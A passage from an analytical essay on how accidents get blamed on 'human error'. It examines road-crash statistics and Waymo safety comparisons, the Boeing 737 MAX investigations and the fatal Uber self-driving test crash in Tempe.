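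The other two assumptions are far too generous. The survey could not measure *n*, because people were driving the cars. It also leaves out the crashes that people prevented by braking for a child or steering around someone else's mistake, just as the hospital's incident forms leave out the 400 doses that pharmacists corrected. If a self-driving car fails in such a situation, it crashes where a person would not have. *h* is high largely because a person was driving every car and so was usually the last to act. The pharmacists' share was 100% for the same reason.

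The best-known attempt to estimate *a* came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) returned to the survey's case files and looked beyond the single critical reason for each crash. They sorted the driver-related factors into five categories: perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, executing a manoeuvre, and incapacitation, which includes drink, illness and sleep. They assumed that self-driving cars would perceive hazards better than people and could not be incapacitated, but would otherwise make the same mistakes.

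Of all the crashes, 23% involved only perception errors and 10% involved an incapacitated driver. Self-driving cars might therefore prevent 33% of crashes (an *a* of about 0.35) and leave the other 67%. Planning and deciding errors played a part in 41% of all crashes, execution errors in 23% and prediction errors in 17%, with some crashes counted in more than one group.

The estimate that self-driving vehicles could prevent a third of crashes was optimistic in some ways. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the researchers assumed every vehicle on the road would drive itself, and that preventing the full third would require perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. Cicchino said self-driving cars would prevent fewer crashes while they shared the road with human drivers. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University,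 thought even a third was too high, because cars with cameras, radar and laser sensors could still miss obstacles. Both comments appear in Transport Topics' *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won't Make Roads Completely Safe*.

The industry objected to the assumption that the cars would otherwise drive like people. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium that includes self-driving companies, replied the same day in PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020). Engineers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, it argued, and the study blamed such behaviour for 38% of crashes. Adding these to the study's own total would bring the preventable share to 72%. (PAVE started from 34%, an early version of the 33%, and called it a share of deaths, although the study had counted crashes.)

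The 72% figure is unreliable, partly because the 38% appears to be the sum of the study's figures for speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%). If so, a crash that involved both would count twice. Obeying the law would also not prevent all of these crashes, since a driver who was speeding may also have misjudged what another car was about to do. But PAVE was right that a company can decide whether its cars speed, so an estimate that assumes they will is not a forecast, and IIHS had not offered it as one. Cicchino told Claims Journal, in *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020), that the aim was to show what would happen if designers failed to deal with the other kinds of error. The headline left out that condition, much as people quoting the 94% had left out NHTSA's warning.

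### How the industry argues now

Advocates of self-driving cars still use the human-error argument, though they no longer centre it on the 94% figure. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2025) that self-driving cars could make roads safer by "removing human error from the equation". To show how much human behaviour matters, he cited an NHTSA study in which more than 55% of the people injured or killed on the roads had tested positive for alcohol or another drug. Like the 94%, this share is of little use for estimating how many crashes could be prevented, because a positive test does not show that the drug contributed to the crash, and the study covered road users in general, not just drivers.

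Farrah also offered better evidence, an analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re of 3.8 million miles driven by the robotaxi company Waymo. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had led to 76% fewer claims for property damage and 100% fewer for bodily injury. The 100% means there were no injury claims, which is weaker evidence over 3.8 million miles than it would be over 300 million. When Farrah addressed a Senate committee the following February, in a second *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), he repeated the phrase about the equation but left out the 100% figure. He added that in San Francisco, Waymo had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 8.04 for human drivers.

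At the same hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), said in *Written Testimony* that human errors such as impairment, distraction and speeding "contribute to the vast majority" of preventable road deaths. "Contribute to" is easier to defend than "cause", and Peña made the claim to explain why Google had started the project. He relied on comparisons of crash rates to show that the cars are safe.

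### Crashes per mile

Crash rates can be measured without deciding who caused each crash. Software lowers the rate when it avoids a crash that a person would have had, and raises it when it causes one that a person would have avoided. Comparing the crash rates of software and human drivers therefore measures the net effect of *a*, *b* and *n* without needing *h*.

The largest such comparison comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same places. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. These figures include crashes that were entirely another driver's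 fault.

The human benchmark is hard to estimate. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Companies that run driverless cars must report any crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, but NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark to compensate. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The conclusion does not depend on this adjustment. Waymo does not apply it to serious injuries or to crashes in which an airbag inflates, which were 82% lower.

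Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. This gives 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Somebody who used 1.9 would conclude that a fleet as safe as human drivers had a crash rate nearly 80% higher than theirs.

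IIHS checked Waymo's record by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and out-of-scope incidents, and read the remaining 736 descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called this some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers. The analysis was independent, but the mileage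 figures came from Waymo, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgments about what a reasonable person would report were subjective.

The choice of benchmark can matter a lot, as it does in San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27, because they used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% with its own benchmark and crash count, and about 76% with IIHS's benchmark and stricter count. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only two crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in these cities is strong, but the exact percentage depends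 on the benchmark and on which crashes are counted.

The reductions are well above the third of crashes that the 2020 study estimated might be preventable. They are compatible with the study, because it described cars that take the same risks as people, and Waymo's apparently do not. The reductions also don't show that the inference from the 94% figure was sound, even though 82% and 95% are close to it. The survey assigned 94% of the crashes of 2005–2007 to drivers, and that figure would be the same if Waymo's software were poor and its crash rate higher.

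When only some cars are driverless, software can stop those cars from hitting others, but it has less influence on a person following too closely. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower. Teoh and colleagues separated such collisions by which vehicle ran into the other. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Vehicles behind ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

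IIHS also judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. If a company advertised that others caused 84% of its crashes, the figure would be as uninformative as the 94%, because a fleet could have the same share with ten times as many crashes per mile.

A low crash rate also doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a careful driver. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but it is less useful to a sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive home or take a robotaxi. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes (31 of 64) were empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. IIHS accepts that this may be a real benefit, but points out that it could shrink or disappear if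 robotaxis add traffic.

Deaths are harder to study because they are rare. At the rate Teoh and colleagues calculated for human drivers, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash. Waymo had none in that distance, which would happen about a third of the time even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

The results also apply only to the system that was on the road, which includes newer vehicles than many people own and remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. The comparison with ordinary drivers therefore cannot isolate what the software contributed. It also does not cover freeways, snowy cities, or cars with driver assistance engaged, which still need a person to supervise them. Outsiders cannot run the same test on other companies' robotaxis, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the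 institute's president, David Harkey, said that the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want the government to make every company report its miles by month and location, and whether a person was supervising.

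## Pilot error and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Aviation has an older counterpart to the 94% figure. Human error has been "implicated" in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, according to the abstract of a paper on accident coding reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Human Error* (2010). That wording means the accidents may have had other causes too. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people within five months, had many causes. In both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and pilots who had the means to stop it did not regain control.

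### One sensor, two crashes

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Part of Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could reverse its commands with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor.

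Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. An engineer had installed the sensor the day before to replace a faulty one, and a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the next eleven minutes. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker vibrated his control column to warn of a stall. Alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew lowered the flaps again for a while, but after they raised them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

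The captain countered these commands by trimming the nose up for several seconds at a time, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He never told the first officer he was doing this. The first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he could not find at first, while air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes. Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed too, but often for only a second or two. About a minute later he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

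Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly afterwards, its left sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one, probably because a bird had hit it, and the captain's stick shaker activated. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. After a second MCAS command, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the remedy in an emergency directive that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued after the Lion Air crash.

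The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, and the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down. The engines remained at take-off thrust, and the aircraft became harder to hold as it sped up. In the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the first officer offers to trim by hand and then reports that it is not working. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the trim motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

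### What a last-actor code would record

A coder who followed the last-actor rule would probably enter "pilot error" for both flights. On the first, the officer at the controls did not trim enough. On the second, the crew left the thrust too high and apparently reconnected the motor.

The rule is harder to apply here than in the hospital case because MCAS kept issuing commands until the end. The last event on the Lion Air recorder is an MCAS command, about a second before the data stop. A coder who counted each command as a new failure would have to enter "system error". Most people would not count that way, because they think of a malfunction as the situation and the pilot's response as the act. But if malfunctions are treated as the situation, the pilots will come last in every accident that begins with a malfunction and that they could in principle have survived.

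Boeing defended itself partly by pointing to the pilots' responsibility. Kitroeff (2019), in the *New York Times*, refers to the company's "repeated assertions" that pilots should have been able to handle the malfunction easily. Some pilots also worried about the focus on the aircraft's design. Albright (2019), who writes about flying for other pilots, accepted that the crashes should lead to scrutiny of how the FAA certifies aircraft, but warned that the "blame game" could obscure a need for better pilot training.

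The best evidence for blaming the pilots is the flight before the first crash. A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the previous night, with the same faulty sensor. After several MCAS commands, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, turned it off again, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. So a crew could survive this failure. But this captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer before take-off, which KNKT thought might have helped him identify the problem, and another pilot travelling in the cockpit could help him.

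His crew told the airline about the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. As a result, neither the maintenance staff in Jakarta nor the next crew knew everything that had happened. Judged only by its outcome, this flight would count as a success for human oversight, even though the incomplete report contributed to the crash the next morning.

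### Nine factors in order of time

KNKT listed nine contributing factors without choosing a main cause. It defined a contributing factor as an act or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The table pairs each factor with the people whose work it mainly concerns, though KNKT did not make these pairings itself.

| Contributing factor to the Lion Air crash | Whose work |
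|---|---|
| 1. Wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions | Design and certification |
| 2. Acceptance of MCAS's reliance on one sensor | Design and certification |
| 3. An MCAS design that was vulnerable to one bad sensor | Design |
| 4. No guidance on MCAS in flight manuals or training | Boeing's manuals and training |
| 5. An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors that did not work | Design and certification |
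| 6. A miscalibrated replacement sensor | Repair shop |
| 7. An installation test that investigators could not confirm | Maintenance engineers |
| 8. Missing details in the aircraft's log | Previous crew |
| 9. Alerts, MCAS commands and radio calls that the crew did not manage effectively | Accident crew |

The fifth factor was an omission that affected several people. Earlier 737s could display a message when their two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On the MAX, the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the aircraft entered service. Lion Air's aircraft did not have the indicator. The pilots therefore had no direct sign that a sensor was wrong, the previous crew had no message to report, and the engineers had less information when they looked for the fault.

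Five of the nine factors concern Boeing's and the FAA's work, but that count does not measure their share of the responsibility. KNKT listed the factors in chronological order and stated that the order does not show how much each contributed. The number of factors also depends on how finely an investigator divides them. The second and third could easily be one, and the ninth could be three, since KNKT found weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication. The committee's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, was less cautious when he presented the report. The Phnom Penh Post quoted him as saying that "everything points back to the manufacturer".

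The evidence for the ninth factor includes problems seen before the crash. The first officer had had trouble identifying the right checklist in training, and an assessor had noted that the captain's teamwork needed to improve. KNKT took both men's difficulties as a sign that the airline's training had not been effective.

### The pilots in Boeing's safety analysis

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" on the industry's scale, because it expected pilots to deal with it. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that expectation in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that crews would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away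 any heavy force on the column, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. They did not experience the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts, all of which a bad angle-of-attack reading would set off at once. The NTSB found that the crews on the two accident flights and an earlier Lion Air flight responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

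In the hospital's formula, *m* is the rate at which pilots fail to contain a sensor failure, and Boeing in effect set it to zero. KNKT observed that the probability calculations in such safety assessments leave out human error, even though designers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. If *m* is zero, a faulty sensor never causes a crash, however often it fails, so a second sensor adds little. Two of the three flights crashed, which is enough to reject a value of zero, though three flights are far too few to estimate *m*.

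This also changes what "pilot error" can mean as an explanation. A designer who relies on pilots to correct a fault is predicting what they will do, and if ordinary crews fail to correct it, the prediction was wrong, however one judges the crews. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, made a similar point in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. He described a gap between the assumptions behind the MAX's certification and the experience of crews facing several alarms at once. The board asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off. Jennifer Homendy, one of the board members who signed the report, later objected to the 94% figure for road crashes.

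This did not clear the pilots. In a statement about the report, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed their actions, which was a task for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

### An official report that blamed only the software

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. It gave the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands "due to erroneous AOA [angle of attack] input", as quoted in Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. The contributing factors also concerned MCAS, the aircraft's certification and Boeing's training material. The report's sections on crew communication, awareness and decision-making fill about two of its more than 300 pages.

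The foreign agencies that had taken part in the investigation objected. France's BEA, which had read the flight recorders, agreed with EAIB about MCAS but considered the crew's performance "insufficiently addressed", especially before MCAS first activated. The BEA thought the pilots should have disconnected the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls the engines' thrust, once the stick shaker began. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and nobody reduced the thrust, even when the overspeed warning sounded. The BEA also thought the captain had used too little electric trim. It wanted EAIB to add these failures to the contributing factors.

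However, the BEA complained that EAIB had not analysed *why* the crew behaved as they did. It did not want "pilot error" to replace "MCAS" as the explanation, and some of its own explanations involve the airline and the aircraft. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience and seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker began. After the Lion Air crash, the airline had sent its pilots the new information about MCAS through a document system that could not show whether they had read or understood it. The excessive thrust was also partly due to the broken sensor, which had kept the autothrottle in its take-off setting.

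The NTSB, which had taken part on behalf of the country where the aircraft was designed, wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and the impact of an object on the sensor. EAIB had suggested that electrical problems caused the bad reading, a finding that the NTSB called unsupported by evidence. The disagreement affects who is responsible, because the manufacturer could be at fault for an electrical problem, but nobody would be at fault for a bird strike. The evidence for a bird strike is fairly strong, but it comes partly from tests by the sensor's manufacturer.

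International rules give participating agencies 60 days to comment on a draft report, and let them have their comments attached if the lead investigator does not accept them. The EAIB attached only links to outdated versions of the comments. The NTSB then took what it called "the unusual step" of publishing its comments itself (NTSB, 2022), and the BEA did the same.

All three agencies had some reason not to be neutral. EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the state owns the airline. Boeing is one of the largest manufacturers in the United States. But the NTSB had criticised Boeing and the FAA in 2019, so its comments are hard to dismiss as a defence of the company, and the BEA reached similar conclusions about the crew. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, who accepted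 Boeing's responsibility but said EAIB seemed to be trying "to sweep under the carpet" failings of the crew and airline. In the same article, Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that such criticism would sow doubt about the main cause of the crashes.

Both concerns are reasonable. Some people involved in the investigation concluded that the crew's performance had played a greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. That is hard to establish when each was probably necessary for the crash. But it seems clear that leaving out the crew's performance makes other accidents harder to prevent. Boeing could change MCAS so that one bad sensor no longer set it off, but this would not help a crew who lost track of their speed during a different failure.

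### Why investigators stop where they do

James Reason, the psychologist behind the "system approach" to error, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are errors and violations by people in direct contact with the work, such as pilots and surgeons, and they usually have immediate effects. The Lion Air first officer's short trim inputs were active failures. The missing sensor alert was a latent condition because it made no difference as long as the two sensors agreed. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises his explanation for why people continue to blame front-line workers, which is that blaming individuals is easier and more emotionally satisfying than blaming institutions.

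An investigator working backwards from an accident can always look for an earlier cause, so logic alone doesn't determine where to stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators follow an implicit **stop rule**. They stop when they reach a cause that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and that they know how to fix, or when the information runs out. "Pilot error" is both a familiar explanation and one with a known remedy, training. Hospital inquiries also often stop at staff behaviour. *Our first review*, a study of official inquiries into serious incidents in Hong Kong's public hospitals, classified about 46% of the root causes found by those inquiries as staff behaviour, such as lapses of concentration. Some of the inquiries had found no other kind of cause.

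The stop rule can also lead investigators to blame a machine. By the time EAIB published its report, MCAS was the most familiar explanation of the two crashes, and Boeing had already changed the software. An investigator could stop at MCAS as comfortably as an earlier one might have stopped at the pilots. Rasmussen's rule predicts that the cause people name will change as they learn about new problems and how to fix them, even if the accidents stay the same.

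The available records can also cover some causes better than others. *Unreliable numbers*, an article on the design of medical devices and other systems, warns that if a machine mishandles a user's attempt to correct an error, its log may record the result as what the user asked for. The MAX's flight recorder, by contrast, had no channel for MCAS activations or the position of the cutout switches, so investigators had to infer both from the trim commands and the stabilizer's movements. They could do this because they had years to work and the help of several technical agencies, but someone coding hundreds of incidents from short summaries could not make the same inferences.

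Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, summarized the general problem as "what you look for is what you find". Every method of investigation assumes something about how accidents happen, and investigators collect the evidence that this assumption makes relevant. According to *Safer Systems*, safety specialists in the 1970s mostly attributed accidents to uncontrolled releases of energy, but from the 1980s they increasingly attributed them to what people had done or failed to do. If so, any rise in the share of accidents recorded as human error may partly reflect a change in what investigators looked for.

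### A coding scheme that looks beyond the pilot

The paper with the 70 to 80% figure introduced the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed in the US military from Reason's ideas. They thought that most accident databases lacked any theory of human error and were therefore of little use for finding remedies. HFACS asks the coder to look for causes at four levels, which the Lion Air crash can illustrate:

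- **Unsafe acts** are the errors and violations of the people at the controls. The first officer's insufficient trim belongs here.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include fatigue, workload, poor teamwork and badly designed equipment. The simultaneous alerts and the captain's silence about his trimming would count.
- **Unsafe supervision** covers failures to train, oversee or correct. Problems that had appeared in both pilots' training came back on the accident flight.
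- **Organisational influences** are decisions about resources, procedures and culture. Lion Air's safety course covered hazard identification and three related topics in a single hour.

HFACS lets a coder enter causes at all four levels, so it avoids the worst fault of a single-cause field. But its upper levels describe the organisation that employs the operator. Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the FAA's acceptance of them have no obvious place there, and a coder would probably record them among the preconditions, as a poorly designed cockpit. An analyst could apply the scheme correctly, tracing causes from the pilots to Lion Air's management, and never examine the manufacturer's role. A hospital that used HFACS to study errors with an AI system it had bought could likewise overlook the system's developer.

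More categories also give coders more to disagree about. In 2001, Wiegmann and Shappell reported that analysts could apply HFACS reliably to airline accidents. But in 2010, Olsen and Shorrock tested the Australian Defence Force's adaptation of HFACS in one of the force's air traffic control units and found low agreement, even for the broad categories. Coders disagreed with each other, and also with their own earlier coding when they coded the same incidents again months later. The participants doubted that they could use the scheme consistently. The adaptation and the setting may partly explain these results, but a database that depends on busy staff to choose among dozens of codes will have the same difficulty.

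In *People or Systems?* (2009), the engineer and psychologist Richard Holden argued that US accident investigators had not moved far from blaming people. In the major airline accidents he reviewed, the NTSB had attributed nearly all at least partly to people, and most to people alone. He thought that industry custom and a basic psychological tendency to blame people were part of the reason.

Holloway and Johnson analysed the board's major reports on aviation, shipping, railways, roads and pipelines and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the reports consistently explored organisational factors and cited them more often than "simple" human errors. The two results may be compatible, because a report can discuss an airline's training over many pages and still name the crew in its statement of probable cause. The result therefore depends on which part of the report researchers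 count. For the same reason, a database built from probable-cause statements could omit most of what the investigators learned about organisations.

### Whether anyone is still responsible

Explaining every error by its circumstances can seem to leave nobody responsible. Frontline staff interviewed in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* raised a similar concern, saying that systems thinking may not adequately account for human error, although everyone in the study considered it the better way to investigate.

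The objection applies to Boeing as much as to the pilots. If the first officer's mistakes came from his training and workload, an engineer's came from deadlines, company habits and FAA guidance. KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions about crews were consistent with industry guidelines and that its reliance on one sensor met all certification requirements. Someone who excuses the pilots because of their circumstances, but not the engineers, needs a reason for the difference.

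Accident investigators usually answer that accountability is not their job. KNKT and EAIB both state in their reports that they investigate to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This division of labour is sensible because people speak more freely when they do not expect punishment, but it works only if a court, regulator or employer takes up the question of accountability. It does not justify EAIB's omission of the crew's actions, which the BEA wanted included to help prevent accidents.

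Reason did not think a systems approach excused everyone. He recommended Neil Johnston's "substitution test", in which one asks whether other people with the same training and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If they would, there is little point in punishing the individual. The test gives a mixed result for the MAX crews. None of the three crews that faced the fault responded as Boeing had expected, which suggests that it was hard for anybody to recognise. But the BEA reports that crews in a simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until the column was light again, and the Ethiopian captain stopped trimming well before that point. The simulator crews were in no danger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

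Boeing's engineers are somewhat less to blame for their assumptions about pilots. Other manufacturers could have made the same assumptions under the same guidance, so the NTSB wanted the FAA to change them for the whole industry. The guidance does not excuse the sensor alert, which did not match the system description Boeing had used to certify the aircraft.

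## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, it relied on an operator in the driver's seat, much as Boeing relied on pilots to contain a faulty sensor. On the night of 18 March 2018, a car driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. She later pleaded guilty to a crime, while prosecutors found no grounds to charge Uber.

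### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
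| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Changes this to "other", an unknown object standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
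| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; can no longer steer around it; begins a one-second delay before braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software did not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

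Uber deliberately built in the delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It didn't warn the operator that the second had started. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

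Going by the logged speeds and the road grip that police measured, the car was a little over 70 feet from Herzberg when the one-second delay began, and full braking from that point would have stopped it in about 68 feet. When the delay ended, the car was about 12 feet away from her.

The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing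 a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot.

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that came with Uber's system, but the tablet had recorded no input for 19 minutes.

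### After the first clause

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the operator, who had failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her own phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed contributing factors, three of which concerned Uber's test division. The division had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively, and did too little about **automation complacency**, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. The Board attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

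A database that kept only the first clause would record a distracted driver. It would omit that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, which let the company run more cars. It would also omit that supervisors rarely watched the videos from inside the cars, although the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed her videos.

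Even the full statement does not mention a software failure. The Board discussed the misclassifications, the braking delay and the disabled Volvo system in its findings, but its statement includes them under Uber's procedures for assessing risk. Coders who had to choose between "human" and "machine" would therefore probably choose "human" even if they read all of it. The Board left out software failure because it regarded errors as normal in software still under development and thought the company should have protected the public from them. That is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it makes the statement a poor source for counting software failures.

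Classifying the crash by its first failure might not help either. Vasquez's last glance down began about 0.4 seconds before the software first misclassified Herzberg, so in a record of only the last six seconds, the driver would be the first to fail as well as the last. To find Uber's earlier decisions, a coder would need a record that started months before the crash.

Researchers using the coding scheme from NHTSA's crash survey would probably have assigned the critical reason to Vasquez, because looking away from the road is a recognition error. Although software was driving, the crash would then have counted toward the percentage attributed to drivers, which people cite as a reason to let software drive. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in his own statement on Tempe that driver error typically accounts for more than 90% of crashes. In Senate testimony about the same investigation,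 the NTSB directly linked the large majority of road deaths to human error.

The missing causes are also the ones that Uber could fix most reliably. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the braking delay and found a way to leave Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Someone who had read only "distracted driver" might have thought of the chime, but not of the software changes.

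### Who faced charges

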